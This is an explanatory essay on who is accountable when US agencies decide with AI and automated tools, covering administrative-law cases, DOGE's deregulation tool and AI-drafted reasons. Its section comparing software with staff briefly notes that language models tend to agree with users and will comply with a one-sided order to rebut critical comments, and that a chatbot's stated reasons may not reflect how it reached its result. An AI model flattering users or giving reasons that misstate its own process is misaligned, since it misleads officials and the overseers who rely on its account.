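# Who is accountable when an agency decides with automated tools: named officials and the duty to understand what they rely on

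## What does it mean to hold an official accountable for a decision made with software?

Government agencies carry out laws by paying disability benefits, licensing power stations, inspecting workplaces and fining companies, and their officials make the decisions. More and more of those officials use software that scores, sorts or predicts, including artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose workings they cannot follow. When a decision made with these tools is wrong, the person affected may want to know who is accountable for it and whether that official should have understood the tool before relying on it.

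The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, collects a yearly inventory of AI uses from federal agencies. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Brookings study *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives nearly the same figure for 2025 but growth of only 69%, because it starts from a higher count for 2024. Agencies marked 445 of the 2025 uses as high-impact. The totals are only a rough guide because agencies report their own uses, and do so unevenly.

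### A cut in home care

In a hypothetical case, a state department pays for carers who help disabled people at home. One woman, who cannot get out of bed, wash or cook without help, has had 50 hours of care a week for years. After her annual reassessment, she receives a letter cutting her hours to 30, though her condition has not changed. The new figure came from a model that the department bought from a software company.

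Four people had a part in the decision. The department head's name is at the bottom of the letter. A programme director chose the tool and signed the contract. A caseworker visited the woman and entered her answers to a long questionnaire into the system. An engineer at the vendor set the weights, which determine how much each answer raises or lowers the hours. Courts have heard real cases much like this one, and vendors are often involved. Brookings found that contractors had a role in 72% of the fully operational federal AI uses for which agencies disclosed the origin.

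### How agencies decide and how courts review them

The main US statute on how agencies must act is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA). Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, expect such administrative law, more than constitutional law, to govern agencies' use of algorithms. The definitions in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* cover only federal authorities and exclude Congress and the courts. A state department like the one in the example is instead accountable under its own state's procedural law and the federal Constitution. But the APA would apply to a federal benefits agency, which could easily have four people in the same roles around the same tool.

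Agencies act mainly through rulemaking and adjudication. In rulemaking, an agency makes a rule for the future, usually for everyone in the same position. For most binding rules, it must publish a proposal, take public comments and explain the final version. In adjudication, it decides a particular case and issues an order. A regulation on how to assess care needs would be a rule, and the letter to the woman would be an order. The term "agency action" covers both, along with licences, sanctions and failures to act. Sanctions under the Act include withholding assistance.

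A person harmed by a final agency action can usually ask a federal court to review it. The best-known ground is that the action was arbitrary and capricious, which in practice means the agency reasoned badly or did not explain itself. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) takes the modern test from *State Farm*, a 1983 Supreme Court case about car safety. The agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. It fails if, for instance, it ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. Judges may not substitute their own preference for the agency's or uphold a decision for reasons the agency did not give.

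Under the U.S. Code the court reviews "the whole record", which in practice means the material that was before the agency when it decided, known as the administrative record. In an ordinary lawsuit each side can also use discovery to compel the other to provide documents, written answers and sworn testimony. Courts typically refuse wide discovery against the government in cases under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). Feinberg's *How to Take Discovery Against the Government in APA Cases* lists exceptions, including bad faith by the decision-makers and cases where the court could not otherwise review the decision meaningfully. So if nobody put the model's test results in the record, a claimant may struggle to obtain them.

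A court that finds against the agency normally cancels the decision or sends it back for the agency to reconsider. It cannot award money damages under the APA. The claimant may sue the United States, the agency or "the appropriate officer". The choice matters less than it may seem, because the court is judging the agency's action and not the officer's personal conduct.

### Accountability as a duty to answer

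A claimant who wins such a case gets a fresh decision. Nobody has necessarily answered for the old one.

Many scholars of public administration use a definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor in the field. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens describes a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a legislative committee, an auditor, an ombudsman, a professional body or a superior. Consequences can include fines, a forced resignation or a humiliating television appearance. Bovens requires only that they be possible, because without that possibility the actor is merely passing on information.

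This definition is narrow and excludes several things that are often called accountability. Posting the model's manual on the department's website, for example, is transparency, which may help a forum but does not oblige anyone to read the manual or answer questions about it. The programme director is accountable in Bovens's sense if a committee of the state legislature summons the director, asks why the department never tried the model on past cases before buying it, and can press for a dismissal if the answer is poor.

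Being accountable is also different from having caused the harm. The caseworker's typing was a cause of the cut, since without it the model would have produced no number. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) adds a second condition for moral responsibility, that the person did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. A caseworker who entered every answer correctly, on orders, without seeing the model's weights, has a good claim to both excuses. But Thompson does not accept ignorance as an excuse when it is deliberate or negligent. By this standard, an executive cannot plead ignorance if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, even if she did not foresee the particular one. This is demanding for someone buying a predictive model, because all such models make errors and the buyer can ask how often and for whom.

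Legal liability is also separate from accountability. A liable party may have to pay compensation or face a court-imposed penalty. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows damages for some wrongs by federal employees, but the United States replaces the employee as defendant, so the Treasury can pay without any official explaining what happened. Conversely, a director can lose her job over a bad tool without owing the woman any money.

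Being accountable for a decision is different from explaining the model. An engineer may be able to explain every weight to a colleague but owe the woman no explanation. The programme director may understand little of the mathematics and still give a decent account of relying on the model: what the department tested it against, how often it was wrong, and who checks the odd results. Busuioc (2020) argues in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* that when software feeds into a human decision, a proper account has to cover both how the output came about and what the humans then did with it. Even a complete explanation of the weights would not show why anyone at the department accepted the figure of 30.

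### Informing, recommending or making the decision

How much there is to explain about the human part of a decision depends on what the tool does. In the home-care case, the model might only inform the decision by showing the caseworker that people with similar answers receive between 25 and 55 hours. It might recommend a decision by proposing 30 hours, which the caseworker can change. Or it might make the decision, with its number going straight into the letter.

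Busuioc found in 2020 that public bodies mostly used algorithms to inform human decisions. Busuioc placed responsibility with the people who supply, adopt and use the algorithms. The Social Security Administration's tools inform its judges' decisions. Engstrom and Ho report that one tool groups similar disability cases for the judges and another flags errors in their draft decisions. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, uses models to pick out likely insider trading for its investigators to look into.

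Legal duties can depend on the role a tool plays in a decision. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, so the right does not cover decisions in which a tool only assists an official. In the United States, OMB's stricter category used to cover tools that "control or significantly influence" certain outcomes. Since 2025 it has covered those that serve as "the principal basis" for them. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found 32 that had dropped out of the stricter category, including a tool for sorting threats at FBI field offices. In over half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the tool was not the principal basis for a decision. The safeguards that apply therefore depend in good part on the agency's own view of how much its staff rely on a tool.

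A tool that only makes recommendations can still change what officials decide. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, describes a risk assessment tool at Immigration and Customs Enforcement that recommended whether to detain people. The tool's role remained formally advisory, but one study estimated that releases fell by half after the agency removed "release" from its possible recommendations.

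Talbert's other example is eCAT, a program that Social Security's disability examiners must use. It takes the examiner through a fixed series of screens and generates the written explanation that later forms part of the record, but it does not propose an outcome. Talbert worries that reasoning with no place on the screens never reaches the explanation, and that a court reading the record cannot tell it is missing. The evidence here is weaker than for the detention tool. Talbert points to one software change that stopped examiners from basing a decision on a particular rule, but has no estimate of how many outcomes it altered.

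Working conditions also make it harder to tell whether the caseworker or the model made the decision. If the caseworker may depart from the model's 30 hours but has to write two pages to justify it, with forty other cases waiting, most people will get the model's number. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, makes this even more likely.

### Three sources of opacity

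Chesterman (2020), in *Through A Glass, Darkly*, sorts the reasons officials may be unable to understand a tool according to the remedy each would need.

The first is secrecy. Eric Loomis received a six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin after a judge cited the seriousness of the crime, his record, and a high-risk score from a program called COMPAS. The company that made COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see how it had arrived at the score. A sentencing court is not an agency, but agencies buy software on similar terms. A court can order disclosure, and a buyer can require it in the contract.

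Complexity is a harder problem, because a program may have grown over many years, as different people added to it, until only a specialist can explain what it does. But governments and courts hire specialists all the time.

The last source is the nature of the model. Deep learning trains a network of many layers on large amounts of data. The network finds its own patterns, which may not match anything a person would recognise. Disclosure and experts help less here because even the designers cannot fully explain a given output. Chesterman sees three options: developing new forms of explanation, accepting that some machine decisions have no explanation, or refusing to let machines make certain decisions. Some developers build a second, simpler model to explain the first. Busuioc points out that the second model only approximates the first and may rely on different variables.

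In the example, the engineer set the weights by hand, so the model is not opaque by nature. If the department head cannot find out why the hours fell, that is because of a contract the department signed or an expert it did not hire. Using a model that is opaque by nature can also be a choice. Busuioc cites research in which simple models with two or three inputs predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, which uses 137, and recommends that public bodies prefer models people can interpret.

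### The problem of many hands

The caseworker is the only one of the four who has met the woman. She has seen the hoist over the bed and knows that the daughter who used to help in the mornings has moved away. She controls only what goes into the questionnaire. The engineer knows that help at night is weighted lightly, but has never heard of the woman and has no say in whether the department treats the result as a suggestion or as final. The programme director knows the price and the vendor's accuracy figures, and could have demanded a trial or refused to buy the tool. The department head could suspend the tool tomorrow, but she probably knows the least about it, since thousands of letters go out under her name.

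Suppose the mistake is the weight given to night-time help. The caseworker can truthfully reply that she never saw it, the director that the vendor vouched for the product, and the head that she relied on her director. The engineer can add that the department was free to check. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it becomes hard to hold any of them responsible. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, a phrase that goes back to Thompson's 1980 article *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. In the later work, Thompson observes that knowledge of a defect and the power to fix it may lie with different people. Staff turnover makes the problem worse. Bovens writes of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions", noting that staff often leave before anyone can see that their ideas worked badly.

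Many people contribute to an agency's decision even without software, but software adds one who is easy to overlook, the engineer who designs it. Whether a model should err towards too many hours or too few is a policy question, and Busuioc argues that designers settle such questions in the code, often without anyone at the agency noticing. The engineer may therefore make welfare policy without holding public office, while a suit under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) runs against the government and its officers.

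Bovens sets out four ways for a forum to assign accountability when many people contributed to a decision. It can hold the organisation as a whole to account, roughly as APA review does, so that the court need not work out who did what. It can start at the top and have the head answer for everyone. It can treat every member as answerable for the whole, though that seems unfair to the caseworker. Or it can judge each person by what they contributed. Bovens thinks the last is morally the most adequate, but it requires information about individual contributions, which is difficult to find when many people were involved.

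Thompson agrees that investigators could pursue individuals much further than they usually do, and rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same. If that excuse cleared the director who bought the model, it would also clear every other director who might have bought it, so nobody could be held responsible. But the individual faults, even added together, can be much smaller than the harm. Thompson therefore proposes appointing overseers in advance who are responsible for finding and correcting defects in how the organisation works. They need to be both independent and well informed, which is difficult in the home-care department because the people who know most about the model bought it or built it.

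## Must the official who signs the decision have considered it personally?

In the home-care example, the department head's name is on thousands of letters, and she has read almost none of them. The woman whose hours fell might expect that to invalidate the decision. Since the 1930s, US courts have been deciding how much of the consideration an official can delegate to other people, and they settled most of the questions before anyone could delegate it to software. Their rulings concern federal agencies, so they can guide a state department but don't bind it.

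### The rule in Morgan

The line of cases begins with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a dispute over the fees that market agencies charged for selling livestock at the Kansas City Stock Yards. A statute let the Secretary of Agriculture set maximum fees, but only after a "full hearing". An examiner took the testimony, an Acting Secretary listened to the oral argument, and the Secretary signed the findings and the order. The market agencies alleged that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence or their arguments, and that everything he knew about the case came from private talks with his employees.

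The trial court struck out this allegation, but the U.S. Supreme Court restored it and ordered the government to answer it. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear" and compared the duty to a judge's. A court's ability to check afterwards whether the evidence supported the findings did not remove that duty. Courts give weight to an official's findings because they assume that he studied the evidence and reached them conscientiously, so they have no reason to give the findings that weight if he did not.

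Hughes accepted that subordinates could hear months of testimony and collect, sift and analyse the evidence for the Secretary, provided that the official who made the findings then considered and appraised the evidence behind them. The defect was that the Assistant Secretary had heard the argument but the Secretary had made the order. If the Assistant Secretary had done both, the case would have raised only the question of whether the Secretary could delegate the whole decision, which the Court left open.

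The rule was limited from the start. Hughes tied it to a statute that required a hearing, and he contrasted such proceedings with "ordinary administration", where officials may take other considerations into account. Most rulemaking today relies on written comments instead of such a hearing.

The same parties returned to the U.S. Supreme Court two years later in *Morgan v. United States* (1938). The Secretary had by then explained that he had skimmed the testimony, read the briefs and conferred with his staff, and the justices accepted this as adequate consideration. They still threw out the order, because the department's own lawyers had drafted the findings and the market agencies never had a chance to reply to them. A further *Morgan* ruling in 1941 largely stopped litigants from questioning officials about how they reach decisions, so the duty to consider survived but became hard to enforce.

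A federal counterpart of the department head could therefore comply without reading the letters by assigning the decisions to her caseworkers. But if the caseworkers send out whatever number the model produces, the defect in *Morgan* recurs at their level. The caseworker saw the hoist over the bed, but the 30 hours came from a model that had only the questionnaire.

### Relying on staff summaries

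Even officials who decide for themselves cannot read everything. In 1972 William Ruckelshaus, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, cancelled the remaining registrations of the pesticide DDT after a hearing that produced a 9,200-page record. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1974), three colleagues summarised the record for him. He also heard oral argument and issued a 50-page opinion. A DDT manufacturer sued to see the summary, but in *Montrose Chemical Corp. v. Train* (1974) the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that the agency could withhold such summaries as part of its internal deliberations.

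An official who relies on a bad summary can end up deciding a different case from the one in the record. The D.C. Circuit considered this problem in *National Small Shipments Traffic Conference v. ICC* (1984). The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated trucking, had let carriers allocate more of their handling costs to small packages. It relied on a Bureau of Accounts study that four of the Commission's offices or sections had criticised in writing. The shippers, who faced several hundred million dollars in higher rates, accused the Bureau of keeping that criticism from the commissioners.

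The court agreed that commissioners could leave the detailed reading to staff and make only the final decision themselves. But people who comment on a proposed rule have a right to have the decision-makers consider their comments, at least in summary. An official who relies on "severely skewed staff summaries" may violate that right. The skew need not be deliberate, since the judges thought it could come from negligence as well as bias.

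The shippers lost on the facts. The commissioners had published a notice admitting that most commenters opposed the study, and their final decision answered each criticism. The judges saw "a lively debate" in the internal memos. One office director had recommended rejecting the study but withdrew the objection a week later, after talking to the Bureau's staff.

The warning about skewed summaries comes from a case in which the court found no skewed summary. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, want to apply it to AI summaries of public comments, but they concede that its limits are "far from clear". It is also hard to use, because a challenger must show that the summary misled the official, and after *Montrose* the agency may not have to hand the summary over. But an agency that used a language model to summarize comments would gain little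 by arguing that nobody intended the software to leave anything out, because negligence is enough.

### Handing the decision to outsiders

Courts are much stricter when an agency passes a decision to someone outside it. In *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, Stephenson (2023) recalls finding the law on this "a confusing mess" as a young law clerk, and credits the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004) with putting it in order.

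Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to decide which parts of the established telephone companies' networks must be shared with new competitors, based on whether a competitor would be "impaired" without access. Conditions varied from town to town, so the FCC let state utility commissions make many of these findings. The court struck the scheme down because, although an official may pass a power to subordinates unless Congress has indicated otherwise, passing it to outsiders such as state commissions requires positive evidence that Congress allowed it.

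The judges reasoned that responsibility clearly stays with the agency when a subordinate decides, but that "lines of accountability may blur" when an outsider does, and the outsider may pursue its own goals. They applied this reasoning even though the outsiders in this case were public bodies.

Outsiders may still contribute to a decision. An agency may make its approval depend on someone else's, as when the managers of a national seashore gave vehicle permits only to drivers who already had one from the neighbouring town. It may have a contractor collect facts, as when one agency hired a firm to survey treatment centres but decided itself which to certify. It may also take advice, if it does not "rubber-stamp" the result. A vague statement that the agency keeps the last word is not enough. The states were defining the markets and applying the legal test to them, although the FCC called this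 fact-finding, and nobody could be sure that the FCC would ever review the outcome.

The home-care model is hard to classify under this scheme. The vendor would call the model's figure advice, since a caseworker can change it. But the engineer's decision to weight night-time help lightly is a judgement about what disabled people need, which resembles the market definitions that the FCC could not delegate to outsiders. However, a paid expert is not always an outsider. In the trucking case, the Bureau of Accounts had hired a statistician, Daniel Boger, to test the criticisms of its study, and the court treated him as equivalent to regular staff. That ruling concerned private contacts during a rulemaking, not subdelegation, but a vendor working closely under an agency's direction could make a similar argument.

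### How far software resembles staff

An agency defending its use of AI will probably prefer to compare the AI with its staff. Officials have always signed work they could not have done themselves. The head of a drug regulator may be unable to redo a toxicologist's analysis, and no court has required her to do so. The agency can argue that if she can rely on a toxicologist she does not fully understand, she can also rely on a model she does not fully understand. The comparison holds only if several things that are true of staff are equally true of software.

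Tillipman, in *Abdicated Judgment*, accepts that officials do not reconstruct all the reasoning of the experts who advise them, but notes that they can ask an expert to clarify a point or reconsider a conclusion that seems wrong. With a vendor's tool, the agency may have neither the contractual right nor the technical skill to find out how it weighed the facts. A chatbot will give reasons if asked, but as Jones and Ünel point out in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, the official may be unable to confirm that they reflect how the system reached its result. People also give reasons that they thought of afterwards, which narrows the difference, but a human expert such as a toxicologist can produce lab notes as evidence.

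Officials can also instruct and discipline staff. They can instruct a language model too, and it follows a new instruction faster than most departments do. The risk of a bad appraisal or dismissal gives an examiner a reason to take care. Nothing comparable applies to a model, so agencies have to put pressure on the vendor through the contract. Tillipman doubts that they have much leverage there, because the government's main civilian buying agency has signed cheap, government-wide deals with leading AI firms on the firms' standard commercial terms.

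Agency staff sometimes object without being asked. Four parts of the Interstate Commerce Commission put their doubts about the trucking study in writing, and the argument that followed helped persuade the court that the commissioners knew what they were deciding. Aida, in *Ticking the Boxes*, imagines a manager who orders an employee to write a rebuttal to a public comment. The employee may develop qualms halfway through, but a language model instructed to "rebut and reject all critical comments" is more likely to comply, because these systems tend to agree with their users. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, lists finding weaknesses in draft proposals among the tasks that might suit a model. An agency could use one to criticize its own draft, but someone there would have to want the criticism and ask for it.

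Software is easier to supervise than staff in one respect, because an agency can rerun a case with a single detail changed. An agency with access to the home-care model can re-enter the same woman's answers, changing only the one about night-time help, and see how much the hours change. A supervisor cannot repeat a caseworker's assessment under the same conditions. Officials who test a tool this way may know more about how it behaves than about how their own staff do, and an agency must in any case be able to justify a model it relies on. The analogy with staff is therefore strongest where the agency can inspect, change and overrule the tool, and weakest where the tool is a closed commercial product that a busy official has no practical way to challenge.

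### One official's independent judgment

When a federal agency negotiates with competing bidders, one official, the source selection authority (SSA), chooses the winner. Under section 15.308 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal contracts, the SSA may use reports and analyses that others prepared, but the decision "shall represent the SSA's independent judgment". The SSA must also document the reasons for the decision, including any trade-offs, such as paying more for a better design.

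Tillipman cites one ruling, in a challenge from a losing bidder, that the official need not duplicate the evaluation board's "extensive analysis", and others that let the official adopt it. But the official cannot simply "parrot back" the strengths and weaknesses that the evaluators listed, and the decision has to show that the official made some comparison of their own.

Tillipman tests the rule on an invented case. A selecting official who is short of staff and close to a deadline uses an AI assistant to read the proposals, rate them, write up their strengths and weaknesses, and recommend a winner in a fifty-page report. The official reads the report, finds no obvious mistakes and adopts it as the agency's decision. A losing bidder challenges the award in the Court of Federal Claims, which reviews contract awards under the same arbitrary-and-capricious test as other agency action. The court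 asks why the winner's better technical score was worth the higher price. The official can repeat the scores, but the vendor controls the system's design and training data, and nobody at the agency can explain how the tool arrived at the two ratings or why the difference between them justified the higher price.

The case is more awkward because the agency's file looks excellent. It has tables, ratings and pages of narrative, probably more than a tired team of evaluators would have written. Judges have long treated written reasons as evidence that someone thought about the decision, but those reasons are much weaker evidence when writing them takes no effort.

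The official could have avoided much of the trouble by writing a separate account of the trade-off, tied to the criteria the agency had announced to bidders. Tillipman would also require the tool to give reasons a person can read, follow those criteria, and link each conclusion to the text of the proposals. Evaluators would have to be able to question and reject its output, and "cosmetic editing" would not be enough.

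An official could also ask the same assistant to write the separate account, and a court that can review only the record might not notice. Even so, the regulation makes one identifiable person responsible for the judgement, which the general law of agency action mostly does not do. That person cannot reply that the evaluation team decided. A similar rule for home care would require the caseworker to explain in writing why this woman needs 30 hours and not 50, and "the model recommended 30" would not be an acceptable answer.

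### Plans to write and repeal rules with AI

Some federal officials have proposed leaving far more to software than Tillipman's selecting official did. The most ambitious plan came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting unit associated with Elon Musk. The Washington Post obtained DOGE's slides on the plan, dated July 1, 2025. According to Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*, a "Deregulation Decision Tool" would examine about 200,000 federal regulations and help agencies put half of them on a "delete list". Ascher and Lewis report that DOGE promised in the slides to save 93% of the working hours and allotted 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal, which is enough time to read about 3,000 words at an ordinary speed. Each public comment would be allotted a hundredth of a second.

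Most of this proposal seems not to have happened. The expected flood of repeals had not reached the White House office that reviews regulations by the time Ascher and Lewis wrote, and DOGE has since disbanded. DOGE's former general counsel has said that agencies would still need lawyers and policy experts to do substantial work after using the AI tools.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) made some use of the tool. In its slides, DOGE credited the tool with "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections", a figure that The Jackpot's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations* quotes from the Post. Three HUD employees also told the newspaper that the department had recently used AI to review rules, according to the radio station WJBC. The Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA* identifies the tool as SweetREX, which an economics undergraduate created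 and which ran mainly on Google's Gemini model. Staff had to justify in writing any disagreement with its recommendations, but not agreement, so it was easiest to let the recommendations stand.

The evidence from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is thinner. CDO Magazine (2025) reported that the slides described deregulation there as "100% AI-written", but that was DOGE's claim about its own product. Deciding to remove a section is also only the first step in repealing it, since a repeal must normally go through rulemaking too.

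More recently, ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Transportation Department intended to draft regulations with Gemini. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) reports that officials apparently believed the model could do 80% to 90% of the work. Undark (2026), which republished the investigation, gives the targets as about 20 minutes for a draft and 30 days from the first idea to a text ready for White House review. "We want good enough," the department's general counsel told colleagues, according to meeting notes. These sources establish what senior officials wanted, but not that a rule written this way has taken effect.

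Agencies have confirmed more modest uses. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, the Transportation Department sorts public comments with AI, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to judge whether each commenter supports or opposes a rule. Dooling and Ascher note in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and the Administrative Procedure Act* that the Small Business Administration used a language model to find regulations that affect small firms.

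The best-documented case of rubber-stamping involved grants, not rules. In 2025 two DOGE staff members at the National Endowment for the Humanities pasted descriptions of hundreds of grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). They based the cancellation of more than 1,400 grants on the answers. One of those grants belonged to a whaling museum that had promised visitors an "inclusive" experience. In May 2026 a federal court held the cancellations unconstitutional. The government had tried to disown the chatbot's reasoning, but the judge said that officials had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the results, which were therefore "the Government's own".

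Under that ruling, an agency cannot escape blame for a chatbot's bias by treating the chatbot as an independent adviser. But the court was deciding who was to blame for the reason for a decision, and officials can be to blame for a reason they never considered. Whether adopting such a reason also counts as reasoned decision-making is a separate dispute.

### Does a person have to write the reasons?

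Dooling (2025), in *Ghostwriting the Government*, argues that officials who have a duty to reason can breach it by having someone else write their reasons. The argument is that writing is connected to thinking. Judges sometimes settle on a ruling and then find that it "won't write", because they notice the flaw only when they try to set out their reasoning. An official who doesn't write the reasons can easily fail to think them through. Dooling thinks editing someone else's draft doesn't solve this, since a busy editor tends to accept the way the draft frames the problem. The argument applies especially to regulators because the APA and the case law require them to give written reasons, a duty that Dooling considers stronger than any that judges or legislators have.

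Dooling accepts in *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand* that Cabinet secretaries may sign rules they did not draft. On this view, a rule is the product of the whole agency, so it is enough that people inside the agency worked out the reasons. The agency may not sign off on text from outside interests, and Dooling counts AI systems among them. This duty is looser than the one in *Morgan*, where Hughes refused to let one official examine the evidence and another make the findings on behalf of the department. Dooling is concerned with rulemaking, where there is usually no hearing.

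Much then depends on what counts as part of the agency. Suppose a staff economist spends a week challenging a model's draft, checks its figures and throws out half of it, while a colleague copies the reasons from a similar rule that the agency issued five years ago. The economist has surely thought harder, yet only the economist has edited text from outside the agency. Dooling's test makes more sense as a safeguard against what usually happens under pressure than as a description of who has reasoned in a given case. Dooling also relies on common experience for the link between writing and thinking, and offers no measurement of how much worse officials reason when they edit an AI draft.

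Jones and Ünel take nearly the opposite view of the law. Nothing in the APA forbids an agency to use software to gather material, summarise it or even recommend a policy, and agencies already pay contractors to read and summarise comments. The agency must base the final rule on evidence, answer the significant comments and explain the rule coherently. A court will strike down a rule that fails these requirements, whether a person or a model wrote it. If the rule meets them, the court will probably not ask how the agency used AI unless something outside the rule gives it reason to. Jones and Ünel think how the agency uses AI can still make some difference. An agency that asks a model for three possible standards, with the pros and cons of each, and then chooses one is safer than an agency that accepts the only standard the model proposes. A judge who already doubts an agency's reasons may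 also doubt them more on learning that they came from AI.

This position better predicts what courts will do. The justices accepted a Secretary who had skimmed the testimony, and procurement judges let officials adopt other people's analysis. No ruling in this line of cases requires the person who signs to have written the reasons. But under the same rulings, officials must consider the analysis they borrow and not just sign it, which is why courts keep using the word "rubber-stamp". Ascher and Lewis argue on this basis that spending 12 minutes on an AI-generated repeal would not be enough. They are probably right about a long or contested rule, though a person could responsibly approve the removal of an obsolete cross-reference in less time.

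The same dispute arises in individual cases. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses Nevada, where generative AI drafts reasons for the referees who decide unemployment appeals, and asks whether thinking is a duty that nobody may delegate. A referee with a long list of appeals can approve a fluent draft in a few minutes. The draft may well be correct, but if it is wrong, the claimant depends on the referee having checked the substance as well as the typing.

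Courts can't enforce a duty to consider unless they can see how the decision was made. In the humanities case, the evidence included the prompts, the answers and testimony from a DOGE staff member. Most challengers will have only the finished text, which a capable model can make thorough enough to satisfy a court. Aida therefore proposes that agencies disclose when they use AI in rulemaking, and perhaps which model and prompts they used. The Department of Veterans Affairs recently implied in a final rule that it had used AI, but declined to explain how.

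## How much must an agency know about a model before it relies on it?

Courts rarely look into how an official reached a decision, but since the 1970s they have required agencies to justify the models they rely on. This duty falls on the agency as a body, so no particular person has to understand the model. The leading cases concern forecasts of pollution and road accidents, made with equations that specialists chose by hand. These cases are the closest US law has to a general standard for AI.

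### Four levels of knowledge

The home-care department could have four kinds of information about its model. It could have the code, meaning the program and the weight it gives each answer. It could have validation results, for instance from a trial in which experienced nurses set the hours for 500 people without seeing the model's figures. It could know the model's limits, such as poor results for people who live alone. Or it could know the reason for one output, such as the answers that cut this woman's hours from 50 to 30.

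A person can have any one of these without the others. The engineer may have the code but no trial results, and the programme director may have good results but be unable to explain a single letter. An explanation of the woman's letter might show what went wrong in her case, but not how often things go wrong for others. So a duty to "understand" a tool is too vague to follow until someone specifies what the agency has to know.

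### Explaining assumptions and admitting limits

In 1979 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited the sulphur dioxide that new coal-fired power plants could emit. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, wanted every new plant to remove 90% of the sulphur, but the EPA let plants that burned cleaner coal remove as little as 70%. It relied on a computer model of the electricity industry, which forecast national emissions of 20.6 million tons in 1995 under either standard. The looser standard would cost half a billion dollars less a year.

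The result that a weaker rule would produce no more pollution than a strict one depended on an assumption that power companies always choose the cheapest option. A strict standard makes new plants expensive to build and run, so the companies keep their old, dirtier plants in use longer.

The Sierra Club challenged the model in the D.C. Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981). The judges acknowledged that such models were imperfect and open to manipulation, and that a slight change in a key assumption could change the results drastically. But they thought the EPA could hardly do the analysis Congress required without a computer. They allowed the model on condition that the agency explained its assumptions and method, answered each objection with reasons, and showed a rational connection between the inputs, the assumptions, the results and its conclusions. The agency also had to let the public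 comment on the model and admit its uncertainties, and responsibility for the policy had to stay with "the agency rather than the computer".

The EPA met these conditions because it had been candid about the model. It had warned that the results were sensitive to a few initial assumptions. When the Sierra Club asked it to reconsider, it ran the model again with higher oil prices and fewer new nuclear plants. In that run, the strict standard produced the larger reduction, by 100,000 tons. The EPA published the result and explained that the extra reduction would cost $1.8 billion.

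*Costle* requires an agency to know a model's assumptions, method and limits, but not to produce the code or justify every number. The EPA's lawyer had no good answer when the judges asked why the minimum was 70% rather than 67% or 72%. The court accepted the figure because, although it started as a hunch about a new cleaning technology, it then did best among the options in the model.

The phrase about the computer also requires less than it seems to. It refers only to "the agency", not to any official within it, and it did not stop the EPA from following its model closely. In practice, an agency keeps responsibility by being able to defend the model as its own choice.

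The court did not ask for validation, and could hardly have, since nobody in 1981 could check a forecast for 1995. When a model can be checked, a court may require the agency to check it. The EPA had relaxed the sulphur dioxide limits for two power plants near Cleveland after finding that its earlier model exaggerated their effect on the air. The Sixth Circuit held in *Ohio v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1986) that relying on the replacement model was arbitrary because nobody had validated it at those two sites.

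A benefits model is easier to check than either of these, because a nurse can assess the same person the same week. If a court applied the Ohio ruling to home care, the department could not rely on the vendor's good results from another state alone and would have to test the model on its own clients.

### The truck drivers' eleventh hour

The most detailed ruling on an unexplained model concerns limits on truck drivers' hours. In 2005 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration kept a rule that let truckers drive for 11 hours a day, up from the traditional 10. It justified the extra hour with a cost-benefit analysis that depended on how crash risk rises with time at the wheel.

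The agency commissioned a study that drew on a database of more than 50,000 truck accidents. The study gave the share of fatal crashes in which the driver was fatigued, broken down by hours of driving. The share was under 1% in the first hour, 4.4% in the tenth and 9.6% in the eleventh. The study gave a single figure of 25% for all hours from the thirteenth onwards.

The agency fitted a smooth curve to these figures and placed the 25% high point at hour 17 instead of hour 13. This made the curve climb more slowly and lowered the estimates for earlier hours. The risk more than doubled between the tenth and eleventh hours in the data, but rose by only 30% on the curve. The agency then divided each hour's figure by the average for the first eleven hours, which the high risk in the eleventh hour had raised.

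The agency revealed this method only when it published the final rule. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued and won on two grounds in the D.C. Circuit's *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, Inc. v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2007). The agency had given nobody a chance to comment on the method, and it had never explained its most important steps. The judges also found no explanation for leaving out the fatigue that builds up over a longer working week.

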